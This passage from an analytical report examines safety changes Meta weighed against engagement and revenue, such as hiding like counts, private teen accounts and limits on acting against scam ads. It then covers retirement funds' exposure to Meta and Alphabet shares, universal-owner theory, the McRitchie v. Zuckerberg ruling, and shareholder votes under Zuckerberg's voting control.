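The second proposal was for software that recognised posts likely to make people unhappy with their looks, so that Instagram could stop recommending them to vulnerable teenagers. For one teenager in ten, such posts made up 57 per cent of the recommendations on the app's Explore page. Mosseri did not approve the project, and two people who had worked on it left. The districts give no reason for his decision, so it is unclear whether he feared losing engagement or doubted that the software worked.

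### Private accounts for teenagers

Strangers can message teenagers who have public Instagram accounts, and Instagram's account recommendations helped some adults find these teenagers. In 2019, a Meta researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default, after almost everyone interviewed had wanted that default for younger and new users. The growth team, whose job was to increase the number of users, predicted that the change would "smash engagement".

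By the spring of 2020, the growth team had estimated that changing the settings would lose the company 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. In April, the company decided to keep its existing settings. According to the school districts' brief, managers then asked the researchers to write a justification for the decision.

The company considered private accounts on Instagram again in August. Staff estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it immediately. Only the growth team opposed the launch, because it expected the number of teenagers using the app each day to fall by 2.2 per cent in five years. The company did not launch the change that year.

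This loss would have had little effect on current revenue. If teenagers bring in 3 per cent of revenue (an invented figure), losing 2.2 per cent of them reduces it by about 0.07 per cent. The growth team probably had the longer term in mind. Other internal documents describe people who join Facebook at 10 to 12 as the most likely of any age group to stay, and one presentation discusses the "lifetime value" of American teenagers. An engagement measure can therefore be a proxy for revenue that the company expects many years later.

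In 2021 the company launched a weaker version. New users under 16 saw a screen with the private option already selected, while existing teenage users kept their settings. One employee wrote that the aim was to look good to regulators, and that the change had a terrible effect on teenagers' engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". That last claim weakens the districts' argument that the estimate of 5.4 million interactions made the benefit obvious. Either the original forecast was too optimistic, or the weaker version lost most of the benefit.

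Meta did not extend private accounts to all teenagers until Teen Accounts, which it announced in September 2024. These accounts also restrict who can message a teenager, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta has not published an estimate of how much engagement it lost. The loss may be smaller than the growth team once feared, partly because the protections miss teenagers who registered as adults. An internal estimate put that group at 30 to 40 per cent of teenagers.

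### A limit set in revenue

The best-documented numerical limit on lost revenue concerns advertisements, not the ranking of posts. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reported from internal documents that Meta had expected to earn about $16 billion, or 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes the limit, which in the first half of 2025 barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue.

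Fortune (2025) puts this limit at about $135 million. Meta earned about $3.5 billion over six months from the ads it considered most likely to be fraudulent, so the limit would have let the team cut less than 4 per cent of that income. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. It banned advertisers only when it was at least 95 per cent certain they were committing fraud, and often charged those it suspected but did not ban more for ads.

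Meta disputes this reading. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue forecast and was not a strict cutoff, according to Search Engine Journal. He added that in a test of the higher charges, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. In NewsNation's *Leaked documents show Meta makes billions from scam ads, report says*, the company called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in fifteen months.

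Even if the 0.15 per cent loss is only a forecast, planning for it shows that the team is willing to give up some revenue for safety. But the team starts from an amount of money rather than from the amount of fraud.

### Do the documents give a fair picture?

Meta told Scripps News that the allegations in the school districts' brief rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", KGUN 9 reported. The districts certainly selected their quotations, and selection can mislead. For example, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, lists a 2018 Facebook document that linked use of the site to lower well-being, but according to the document, the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time. Quoting only the first finding would give the wrong impression.

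The selection of cases matters most when estimating how often a company rejects safety changes that reduce engagement. If Meta considered 100 such changes and approved 90, its opponents could still fill a legal brief with the ten it rejected, and no outsider knows how many it considered. Selection is a much weaker reason to doubt a particular case, such as Project Daisy, where the test results and the decision are both on record.

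Testimony has revealed little about how companies make these decisions. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that he did not give the News Feed or Instagram teams goals for increasing time spent. Massachusetts cites a December 2015 email in which he listed a 12 per cent increase in time spent over three years among the company's goals. The email predates his statement by more than five years, so it does not prove the statement false, but it shows that increasing time spent had been a goal before.

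In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in a lawsuit brought by American states that the company had consistently put profit before safety. He said that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*. The two sides settled just after Mosseri began defending the company's record, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify there.

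The companies also argue that harmful feeds are bad for business because they drive away users and advertisers. Facebook told staff in a training video from the time of the 2018 change that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Zuckerberg said publicly in October 2021 that advertisers do not want to appear next to angry posts. Clegg had argued earlier that year that society would lose many benefits if feeds had no personalised ranking.

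In some cases, improving the feed was better for the company in the long run. YouTube eventually benefited from its move to watch time in 2012, and extra clickbait on Facebook eventually reduced activity there.

YouTube's decision in 2019 is harder to judge. That January, it began recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those claiming the earth is flat. It later said that Americans were spending 70 per cent less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not follow. Most of those viewers may have watched something else on YouTube instead, in which case the change cost the company little.

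The argument fails for Project Daisy, at least over the period of the tests, because the change that made people feel better also lowered revenue. Advertisers offer users little protection from this kind of harm. They may complain when their advertisement appears beside a violent video, but they cannot see that a teenager has been comparing herself with others for two hours. Advertisers who run scams cause the harm themselves.

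### A veto or a price limit

If revenue had a veto, the company would refuse every change with a measurable cost. If it put a price limit on safety, it would accept changes up to some level of loss. The main cases compare as follows:

| Change | Expected or measured cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by MSI, 2018 | Less time spent, but mostly more daily users | Launched |
| Removing the downstream boost more widely, 2020 | Possible loss of MSI | Refused if the loss was material; tests for political posts in 2021 |
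| Demoting posts "bad for the world", 2020 | Fewer sessions | Weaker version launched |
| Hiding like counts by default, 2020 | 1% of advertising revenue | Refused; optional from 2021 |
| Private accounts for teenagers, 2020 | 2.2% of daily teenage users in five years | Refused; partly launched in 2021 and fully in 2024 |
| Action against scam advertisers, 2025 | Up to 0.15% of revenue | Allowed |

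Most of these decisions fit a low limit on losses better than a ban on any loss. Zuckerberg objected to a "material" loss of MSI, which leaves room for a small one, and the scam team could take measures that cost up to 0.15 per cent of revenue. The company refused to give up 1 per cent for Project Daisy, so a single limit would fall between the two figures. But no document shows that the company applied one limit to both decisions, which were five years apart. A fixed limit on losses of current revenue also doesn't explain why the company refused private accounts, which would probably have cost it less than 0.15 per cent.

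Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, said under oath that safety changes were "generally pretty difficult" to get through if they could noticeably affect growth or the number of daily users. She thought this was an important reason why Instagram had not dealt with recommendations that were harmless individually but harmful in bulk, such as a page full of dieting tips.

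A low limit on losses rules out some changes entirely. Removing personalised ranking from Facebook and Instagram might cost 10 to 20 per cent of revenue, far more than anything in the table, so a company with a limit below 1 per cent would never approve it. Dropping one signal could pass easily. The team that worked on posts "bad for the world" found a version of its change that passed.

Outside pressure can also raise the loss a company will accept. Facebook gave comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts after the Capitol riot, and Meta made all teenagers' accounts private while hundreds of school districts and most American states were suing it. Some of these changes may have become cheaper by then, and better evidence of harm may have persuaded sceptical managers. But a company is much more willing to give up 1 per cent of revenue if refusing might lead to a large fine.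 The settlement of August 2026 requires Meta to limit like counts for young users, six years after it shelved Project Daisy.

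## What retirement funds own, and whether savers gain from the status quo

Savers had no part in Meta's decisions about like counts, private accounts or how much weight to give reshares. But their retirement funds own a large part of Meta and Alphabet, so they would lose money if a change to the feed lowered either company's share price.

### From a pay packet to a Meta share

Much of the money that people save for retirement goes into platform shares through index funds. An index fund holds the companies on a published list in the same proportions as the list, so nobody at the fund decides whether Meta is a good investment. In most large indexes, the proportion, or weight, of company i is

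wᵢ = Mᵢ / (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ)

where Mᵢ is the market value of the shares that outside investors can trade. For the end of October 2026, MSCI (2026) gives a value of $1,351 billion for Meta and $89,612 billion for all 1,248 companies in its World index, which covers 23 developed countries. Meta's weight is therefore 1.51 per cent. Alphabet has two classes of listed shares, which together make up another 3.28 per cent.

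An American employee might instead pay into a fund that tracks her own country's market. The largest such fund run by Vanguard (2026) holds shares in about 3,500 American companies. At the end of June it had 1.7 per cent of its money in Meta and 5.2 per cent in Alphabet. If she pays in $500 a month, $8.50 goes into Meta shares and $26 into Alphabet shares. The fund normally buys these shares from other investors, so Meta receives none of her money.

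British retirement savings are invested in a similar way. Most money in defined-contribution pensions, where retirement income depends on what people pay in and how the investments perform, is in passive global share funds, according to Stapleton in *Is it right to have 25% of DC pensions invested in just seven companies?* Few savers pick these funds. The Pensions Regulator's *Master trust asset allocation 2026* (2026) covers 25 multi-employer schemes' default funds, which hold the savings of members who don't choose a fund. At the end of 2025 these default funds held £208 billion, with 65 per cent of it in shares and 62 per cent in listed shares outside Britain.

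In spring 2024, PensionBee, a British online pension provider, estimated that about 10 per cent of defined-contribution savings were in seven American technology companies: Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Tesla and Meta. It averaged three default funds and calculated that a typical pot of £20,000 had £286 in Alphabet and £151 in Meta.

The regulator's figures allow a rough update. The same seven companies made up 23.7 per cent of MSCI's World index in October 2026. Foreign shares make up 62 per cent of default savings, so if they follow that index, the seven companies account for nearly 15 per cent of those savings. A £20,000 pot would then have about £410 in Alphabet and £190 in Meta. The true amounts are probably a little lower, because some of the foreign shares are in emerging markets.

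Exposure also depends on age. In the regulator's data, shares make up 77 per cent of a member's savings thirty years before retirement but 26 per cent at retirement, as the funds move into bonds. On the same assumption about the index, the proportion invested in Meta falls from about 1.2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. People close to retirement would have the least time to recover from a fall in Meta's share price, but they have the smallest proportion of their savings in the company.

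Funds differ as well. PensionBee's *Top 10 holdings in your pension* (2026) lists the largest companies in each of its plans, as a percentage of the part invested in shares:

| Fund or index | Date | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, whole American market | June 2026 | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| MSCI World | October 2026 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| PensionBee default, under 50 | December 2025 | 1.9% | 4.4% |
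| PensionBee default, 50 and over | January 2026 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| PensionBee Climate Plan | January 2026 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| PensionBee Shariah Plan | February 2026 | 4.2% | 8.5% |

Savers who choose the Climate Plan for ethical reasons own almost as much of Meta as those who make no choice. Savers in the Shariah Plan own more than twice as much, because it tracks only 100 companies.

### The largest holders

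After Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's largest owners are fund managers. Simply Wall St puts BlackRock at 6.6 per cent of the shares, Vanguard Capital Management at 5.6 per cent, FMR (the parent of Fidelity) at 4.3 per cent and Capital Research and Management at 3.6 per cent. HoldingsIntel's *Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) lists the same top three institutions for the third quarter of 2026. Vanguard as a whole may own more than this one unit does. PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot* shows that the whole group reported 200 million shares at the end of 2025, nearly 8 per cent of the company.

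These asset managers hold most of the shares for clients, including pension funds and people with retirement accounts. A fall in Meta's share price mainly reduces the clients' wealth, although it also lowers the managers' fees.

Public pension funds publish some of their holdings. Los Angeles Fire & Police Pensions' *Top 25 Equity Holdings as of June 30, 2026* (2026) lists $160 million in Meta and $476 million in Alphabet. The fund's *Top 25 Equity Holdings as of December 31, 2025* (2026) lists $178 million in Meta and $328 million in Alphabet. Maine's public pension system has $70 million in Meta and $213 million in Alphabet. MainePERS's *Holdings and Market Value* explains that the system invests in each company in proportion to that company's share of the market.

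If Meta's shares fell by 20 per cent, the Los Angeles fund would lose $32 million and Maine's $14 million. Retired firefighters would not receive smaller pensions, because these funds pay an income based on salary and years of service. If the fund runs short, the employer has to pay in more, so taxpayers carry much of the risk.

### A saver with $100,000

Someone with $100,000 in Vanguard's fund has $1,700 in Meta. If Meta's shares fall by 20 per cent and nothing else changes, she loses

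$100,000 × 1.7% × 20% = $340

or 0.34 per cent of her savings. If she would otherwise have retired with $500,000 from this money, she retires with $498,300.

A fall of 20 per cent is slightly below the 24 to 48 per cent range estimated earlier for removing personalised ranking altogether. At 48 per cent she would lose $816. Dropping the harmful signal in the engineer's example, which was worth 0.1 per cent of revenue, would cost her $4.

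A saver's choice of fund can matter more to her than a one-fifth fall in Meta's share price. Vanguard's fund charges 0.03 per cent a year, while the average fund of its type charges 0.97 per cent. On $100,000, the average fund would charge her about $940 more a year, nearly three times her one-time loss from that fall.

The same fall in Alphabet's share price would cost her $1,040. But Alphabet also earns money from search and cloud computing, so changing YouTube's recommendations alone would be unlikely to cause a fall that large.

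Vanguard's $2.3 trillion fund would lose $7.8 billion on Meta, and all holders of Meta's tradable shares together would lose about $270 billion.

### Why small stakes rarely produce organised resistance

To defend the ranking for the sake of her $340, the saver would first have to learn of the proposed change and connect it with her pension. Many would not. Only a quarter of British savers know where their pension is invested, according to industry research reported by Witherden in *Do you know where your pension is invested?*

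She would also have little reason to act, because she would keep the $340 from a successful campaign whether or not she had joined it. This is the same free-rider problem the engineer faces, but among many millions of people. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that, for this reason, small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Zuckerberg has far more at stake than she does, since the same fall in the share price would cost him about $42 billion.

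For the same reason, savers are unlikely to organise against the ranking, even if it makes them poorer on the whole.

### When a diversified investor gains from the change

The status quo might make retirement savers poorer, because a fund that holds shares in Meta also holds shares in thousands of other companies that may suffer from what Meta does. Those companies' workers may sleep badly or lose hours to a feed, and bitter politics may make a country a worse place to do business.

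Let hᵢ be the fraction of company i that an investor owns and ΔVᵢ the change in that company's value when a platform changes its feed. Her wealth then changes by

ΔW = h₁ΔV₁ + h₂ΔV₂ + … + hₙΔVₙ

Company 1 is the platform. A founder has a large h₁ and owns very little of anything else, so only the first term matters to him. An index investor owns roughly the same tiny fraction h of every company, which gives

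ΔW = h × (ΔV₁ + ΔV₂ + … + ΔVₙ)

A saver gains if the other companies in her fund together gain more than the platform loses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safer feed cuts Meta's value by $150 billion, about a tenth, and adds $300 billion to the value of all the other companies. A saver with $100,000 in the fund would lose $170 on Meta and gain about $340 on the rest, while Zuckerberg would lose $20 billion.

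The same sum gives the break-even externality, meaning the harm to the other companies at which the investor is equally well off with or without the ranking. As a percentage of their value, it is

x = w₁ × f / (1 − w₁)

where w₁ is the platform's weight in her fund and f is the percentage by which its shares would fall without the ranking. With a weight of 1.7 per cent and a fall of 20 per cent, x is 0.35 per cent. If the ranking lowers the value of everything else in the fund by more than that, she would be better off without it.

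This break-even point changes if other companies gain or lose business because of what happens to Meta. In the 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram, some of the lost time went to YouTube. Advertisers would probably follow, and the saver owns Alphabet too. On the other hand, Meta buys a great deal of computing equipment. If it cut that spending, suppliers such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, which make up 10.7 per cent of Vanguard's fund, might fall as well. The second and third rows below use invented figures for these effects:

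| When Meta falls by 20% | Saver's loss on $100,000 | Break-even harm to the rest of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $340 | 0.35% |
| Other companies in the fund gain half of what Meta loses | $170 | 0.17% |
| The three chip companies fall by 2% | $554 | 0.56% |

In all three cases, a harm of about half a per cent or less would be enough to cancel her gain from the ranking. It is much harder to say whether the harm is that large.

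### Universal owners and shareholder welfare

The corporate governance writers Robert Monks and Nell Minow introduced the term "universal owner" in the 1990s for a fund so large and diversified that it owns a slice of the whole economy. Such a fund cannot escape a harm by selling one company's shares and buying another's, because it also owns the companies that bear the harm. Under universal-owner theory, the fund should press companies to reduce harms that cost its portfolio more than they earn it.

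Frederick Alexander, who heads the investor advocacy group The Shareholder Commons, applied the theory to Meta when a shareholder brought the lawsuit *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. His *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* describes the plaintiff's argument that Meta earned its profit in ways that threaten public health, political stability and the rule of law, and that this may leave diversified shareholders with a net loss. By his account, the complaint does not claim that Meta's conduct hurt its own finances or that directors owe duties to users.

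The complaint also describes a conflict of interest between these shareholders and the people who run the company. Nearly all of Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta, and the company requires its directors to own its stock. Outside directors must hold at least 4,570 shares or $750,000 worth, whichever is less. Directors can also own other investments, so the requirement creates a much weaker conflict than Zuckerberg's holding does.

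Alexander does not estimate the damage to other companies. He cites a report for the United Nations on environmental externalities to support the general claim that harm to the economy lowers portfolio values, but those externalities are easier to price than the effects of a feed. He explains how diversified investors could lose from engagement-driven ranking but does not establish that they do.

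In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales add an argument that doesn't depend on portfolio returns. They observe that people give up money on ethical grounds in everyday life, for example by buying a cleaner car than they need to, and see no reason why the same people should want only profit from the companies they own.

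The usual reply, from the economist Milton Friedman, is that a company should make as much money as it legally can and let its shareholders give to good causes. Hart and Zingales answer that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could avoid it. A saver who has an extra $340 because of a harmful feed cannot use that money to give a teenager back a year of sleep, but Meta may be able to prevent some of that harm by changing a weight in its ranking system.

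In the notation used above, the saver then supports the change if

ΔW + b > 0

where b is the amount she would personally pay to prevent the harm to other people. If removing the ranking cost her $340 and she valued the result at $400, she would want Meta to remove it even if no other company gained a cent.

### What savers say they want

In an April 2024 PensionBee survey of 1,000 British savers with pensions, 68 per cent supported a shareholder resolution asking Meta to report on the risks of generative AI, such as misinformation (*Pension savers call for transparency and accountability in AI practices*, 2024). A resolution for an independent assessment of how Google's advertising affects human rights had 65 per cent support.

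In a separate survey of 378 PensionBee customers, 72 per cent thought shareholders should use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI. White (2024), in *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address pension savers’ concerns surrounding AI*, contrasts this result with the Meta resolution's 17 per cent of the vote. The comparison exaggerates the gap between savers and the funds that vote for them, because the 17 per cent is a share of all votes, including Zuckerberg's.

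The surveys are weak evidence about feeds. A report on AI risks costs a shareholder almost nothing, and someone who wants one might still refuse to lose $340. Answers also seem to depend on who is asked. Support for a committee on AI risks at Amazon was 68 per cent in the larger survey but 45 per cent among PensionBee's customers. To measure b, researchers would have to describe a particular change to the feed and tell people how it would affect their pension.

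### Objections to universal ownership

Measurement is the most obvious difficulty. A harm of 0.35 per cent is enough to change the saver's answer, but nobody could detect an effect that small in the value of Vanguard's fund, because the standard deviation of its returns is about 13 per cent a year. Researchers would have to add up the effects on health, work and politics separately, then estimate how much each affects company profits. They would also have to subtract the benefits that other companies get from the feed, such as cheap advertising for small manufacturers.

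A more basic objection is that most of the harm may never affect company profits. If a feed makes a fifteen-year-old miserable, she and her family bear nearly all of the harm. Suppose one dollar in ten of the total damage shows up in the value of listed companies. Investors would then lose more from a 20 per cent fall in Meta's shares, about $270 billion, than from the damage the feed does, unless that damage exceeded $2.7 trillion in total. A rational universal owner could therefore support a feed that did society far more harm than good.

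The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita raised a similar problem about climate change in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023). Much of the damage from emissions falls on people and places that large index funds have little invested in. He also pointed out that one manager runs many funds with different holdings and owes duties to the investors in each. A campaign that helps a whole-market fund could hurt the same manager's technology fund.

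Individual savers have different interests too. A member of PensionBee's Shariah Plan has 4.2 per cent of her shares in Meta, so her break-even point is about 0.9 per cent, two and a half times that of the saver in Vanguard's fund. A retired person with most of her money in bonds has very little to lose. Some savers have teenage children, and others enjoy the feed and would pay to keep it. Hart and Zingales would settle such disagreements by letting shareholders vote. This gives more say to people with larger savings and none to people with no savings, including most of the teenagers concerned.

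These objections weaken the claim that diversified investors will make the platforms safer. They do much less to support the claim that savers need the ranking to stay on, because savers would lose little if it were switched off, however one measures the harm.

### Votes, duties and fear of a falling market

Pension investments could still help keep engagement-driven ranking in place, even if no saver wants that, most directly through shareholder votes. Fund managers usually cast these votes, and they may side with a company's management out of habit. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index fund managers have good reason to defer to management, because they pay for any effort to improve a company while their clients receive nearly all of the gain.

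The manager of a fund like Vanguard's has little financial incentive either to campaign for safer feeds or to defend engagement-driven ranking. If a campaign raised the value of the whole $2.3 trillion fund by 0.1 per cent, savers would gain $2.3 billion. A manager who charges 0.03 per cent would earn about $700,000 more a year, and would risk annoying companies whose staff pension plans it would like to run. If Meta's share price fell by 20 per cent, the fund's yearly fees would drop by about $2.3 million, from a total of nearly $700 million.

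At Meta, the fund managers cannot decide the outcome. Meta counted 1,758 million Class A shares, with one vote each, at its annual meeting in May 2026. The 342 million Class B shares, mostly Zuckerberg's, have ten votes each. All the Class A shares together therefore carried 34 per cent of the votes. Passive funds' votes may spare Zuckerberg some embarrassment, but he does not need them to keep the ranking on.

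Pension managers also have a fiduciary duty to their members, which applies to the portfolio as a whole. People often take this duty to mean seeking the highest return, and a manager who does so might oppose any change that lowers Meta's profit. Alexander argues that managers must instead stop a company from raising its own value where this lowers the portfolio's total value. Alexander writes as an advocate, and a manager could hardly follow this reading without some estimate of the harm.

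The duty does not force managers to keep these shares. Reuters reported in *British pensions giant reducing US exposure over tech risks* (2026) that Border to Coast, which looks after about £120 billion for British local government pensions, is moving 5 to 10 per cent of its listed American investments to Europe and Asia because it has too much money in a few technology giants. It is doing this to reduce financial risk, and selling shares to another investor does not change the feed. A fund that tracks an index, however, has to keep Meta shares as long as the index includes them.

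Politicians might also hold back from regulating a platform because they fear a market fall and anger from people whose pensions shrink. This motive would be hard to prove, since few officials would admit to it. It is doubtful in Meta's case, because a 20 per cent fall in Meta's shares would take only about 0.3 per cent off MSCI's World index. The index lost 0.75 per cent in October 2026 with little effect on anyone's retirement.

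American states have acted against Meta even though public pension funds like Maine's own its shares. Financially, suing was the better choice for a state. If 40 states (an illustrative number) shared the settlement of up to $18 billion equally, each would receive $450 million. Paying the full sum would cost Meta about 1.2 per cent of its market value, which would reduce the value of a holding the size of Maine's by less than $1 million.

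In Britain, however, pension funds face some political pressure to invest less in American tech companies. The think tank New Capital Consensus wants the government to tax pension funds that keep less than 30 per cent of their money in productive British assets, according to Pensions Age's *Govt urged to stem flow of UK pension capital into US tech stocks*. It objects to savers' dependence on seven American companies and to the loss of investment at home. Its argument is not about harm to users, but a government that took this advice would have less reason to worry about Meta's share price.

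A fall that spread beyond Meta would hurt savers more. Technology companies make up 41 per cent of Vanguard's fund, so if they lost a fifth of their value, a saver with $100,000 in it would lose more than $8,000. Politicians have good reason to fear such a fall, but only a collapse of confidence in AI spending would cause it. A newest-first feed on Instagram could contribute only by reducing the advertising income that pays for Meta's share of that spending.

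## What shareholders can do through duties, votes and lawsuits

An investor cannot order Meta to change a harmful feed, even if she is sure that it costs her portfolio more than it earns. Meta's directors, and the managers they appoint, decide how the feed works. Shareholders have tried to influence those decisions by claiming that directors owe them a wider duty, by voting at annual meetings and by suing.

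### The claim that directors owe a duty to diversified investors

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who runs a website on corporate governance, sued the company's directors in October 2022, according to Mondaq's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. He sued in Delaware, whose law sets the directors' duties because Meta is incorporated there. ABC News' *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company* lists the harms he blamed on Meta's platforms, including mental health problems among young Instagram users, human trafficking and election misinformation.

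His argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* had four steps:

1. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders.
2. Sensible stockholders diversify, and most of Meta's do. In June 2023, institutions held 75 per cent of its publicly traded shares.
3. A diversified portfolio rises and falls with the whole economy, so directors must run Meta in the way that is best for the economy.
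4. Meta's directors have much of their own wealth in Meta, which gives them a conflict of interest, so they must prove to a court that their decisions are fair.

The fourth step would have had the largest practical effect. Delaware courts normally apply the business judgment rule, under which they presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and defer to their decisions. When directors have a conflict of interest, a court may instead apply a much stricter test called entire fairness, which puts the burden of proof on the directors. Meta's directors would have had to show that its business did not harm the economy as a whole. Nobody can measure that effect precisely, so they could have lost even if the feed did no net harm.

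The judge, Travis Laster, dismissed the case on 30 April 2024. He held that "its stockholders" means people who own shares in that particular company, in their capacity as its owners, which lawyers call the firm-specific model. Laster thought the point so basic that no Delaware court had felt a need to state it, and binding decisions of the state's Supreme Court rest on it. This reading also removed the conflict of interest, because if the directors' duty is to raise the value of Meta, owning a lot of Meta shares gives them a reason to do so.

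The defendants had pointed out that Meta's share price had risen. Laster replied that this did not answer McRitchie's complaint, which was that other investments were worth less than they would otherwise have been. He also called externalities a serious concern, but doubted that a duty to diversified investors would cure them. He cited the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who observe that companies can raise the value of a portfolio by producing less and charging more. An investor who owns both Meta and Alphabet might likewise gain, at the advertisers' expense, if the two competed less for advertisers.

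In Laster's view, governments should regulate externalities. Delaware has about a million people and cannot force any company to use its law. If it made directors responsible for the whole economy, companies that disliked this could incorporate elsewhere.

He added that under Delaware law, directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal to the company, even if the profit exceeds the fine. The law thus rejects some economists' view that a fine is a price, which a company should pay whenever breaking the law earns more than the fine costs. A platform's board therefore may not simply choose a $10 billion fine over losing $10 billion in revenue a year. But this applies only where a law requires a change to the feed, and most of the ranking decisions described so far broke no clear rule.

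### Changing the duty in the company's charter

Laster said that companies could adopt McRitchie's model voluntarily by writing it into their charter, the founding document that sets out what a company is for and who controls it. He described three ways:

- The charter could limit the company's purpose to businesses that benefit diversified investors and do not profit at the expense of the economy.
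- It could restrict the powers of the company and its directors to promoting the welfare of diversified investors.
- It could state that directors owe their duties to stockholders as diversified investors.

Delaware law already provides for public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Laster took this as a sign that the law would allow his third option.

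Ordinary shareholders at Meta cannot adopt any of the three clauses themselves. In Delaware the board must propose a change to the charter, and holders of a majority of the votes must then approve it. Zuckerberg has 60.8 per cent of the votes, so he can block any such change and replace directors who propose it. The founders of a new platform could adopt one of these clauses from the start, and Laster suggested that they might then raise capital more cheaply if enough investors wanted such terms.

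### What directors may do without being forced

Laster wrote in the ruling that directors must seek to maximise the company's value over the long term, and under earlier Delaware decisions they need not work to any fixed time horizon. The ruling therefore does not support the common belief that the law compels companies like Meta to earn as much as possible for shareholders right away. Laster called McRitchie's description of the firm-specific model a caricature. Directors can and should consider how a decision affects society, because a company whose harmful conduct makes it a "pariah" will not create durable value for its owners.

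The law allowed Meta to hide like counts on Instagram by default, but its managers chose not to after a test, Project Daisy, cost 1 per cent of advertising revenue. Meta's board could have accepted that cost on the ground that happier users stay longer and are less likely to sue. A shareholder who objected would have had to overcome the business judgment rule, and would almost certainly have lost. Meta made a similar point in its defence against McRitchie, arguing that directors may consider wider interests but do not have to, according to Mondaq.

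This freedom has some limits. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge (2024), in *Some Preliminary Thoughts About VC Laster's New Delaware Chancery Court Opinion*, reads the ruling as confirming that Delaware follows *Dodge v. Ford*. In that 1919 case, a Michigan court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a larger dividend after Henry Ford said he would rather use the profits to lower prices and employ more people. On this reading, directors may help users only as a means of benefiting shareholders in the long run. A Delaware court applied the same idea in 2010 to Craigslist, a classified advertising website, when it cancelled a takeover defence that the controlling shareholders had justified by their wish to preserve the site's service to its community.

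Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks directors have more discretion. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, he agrees that courts cannot compel a board to reduce externalities but objects to Laster's insistence that directors focus on a single company's value. His first argument draws on companies with a controlling owner. Sinclair Oil once took nearly all the profits of a Venezuelan subsidiary as dividends, partly to invest elsewhere, and left it too little to expand. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed this because the other shareholders received their proportionate share. If a board may run a company to suit the controlling owner's other investments, Gordon argues, it may also consider the other investments of diversified owners.

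Gordon's second argument is that boards already take their shareholders' diversification into account. A shareholder with all her money in one company might want it to buy unrelated businesses to reduce her risk. Diversified shareholders can spread their risk themselves, and companies that want a high share price avoid such purchases. He concludes that a board may also avoid harming the rest of the economy, as long as its shareholders accept the result.

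The two professors would probably agree about Project Daisy but might disagree about removing personalised ranking altogether, which could cost Meta 10 to 20 per cent of its revenue. Under Bainbridge's reading, the directors would need to believe that removing it would eventually leave the company better off, while under Gordon's they could remove it because of the harm alone. Under either reading, other shareholders could not force the board to act.

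### How a founder's votes change the arithmetic

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Nearly all of them are requests that the board may refuse even if a majority supports them. At a company with dual-class shares, the published result also hides what most investors think. If the founder opposes a proposal,

s = t / (1 − c)

where t is the proposal's share of all votes cast, c is the founder's share of the votes cast and s is support among everyone else. If the founder casts 60 per cent of the votes and a proposal gets 20 per cent, s is 20 / 40, so half of the other votes were in favour. No proposal he opposes can get more than 40 per cent.

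Zuckerberg held 60.8 per cent of the voting power at Meta's meeting on 27 May 2026. Because many other shareholders did not vote, his 3.42 billion votes were about 69 per cent of those cast on the shareholder proposals. A proposal that every other voter supported would have received about 31 per cent.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official counts. The blogger corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, recalculated them without Zuckerberg's votes:

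| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

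Most outside investors want more power over Meta. The proposal for one vote per share asked the board to phase out the founder's extra votes within about seven years, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. If Meta published voting results by class of share, corpgov's calculation would be unnecessary. PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta* records that an earlier proposal to publish them won 17.1 per cent of all votes, and support has grown slightly since.

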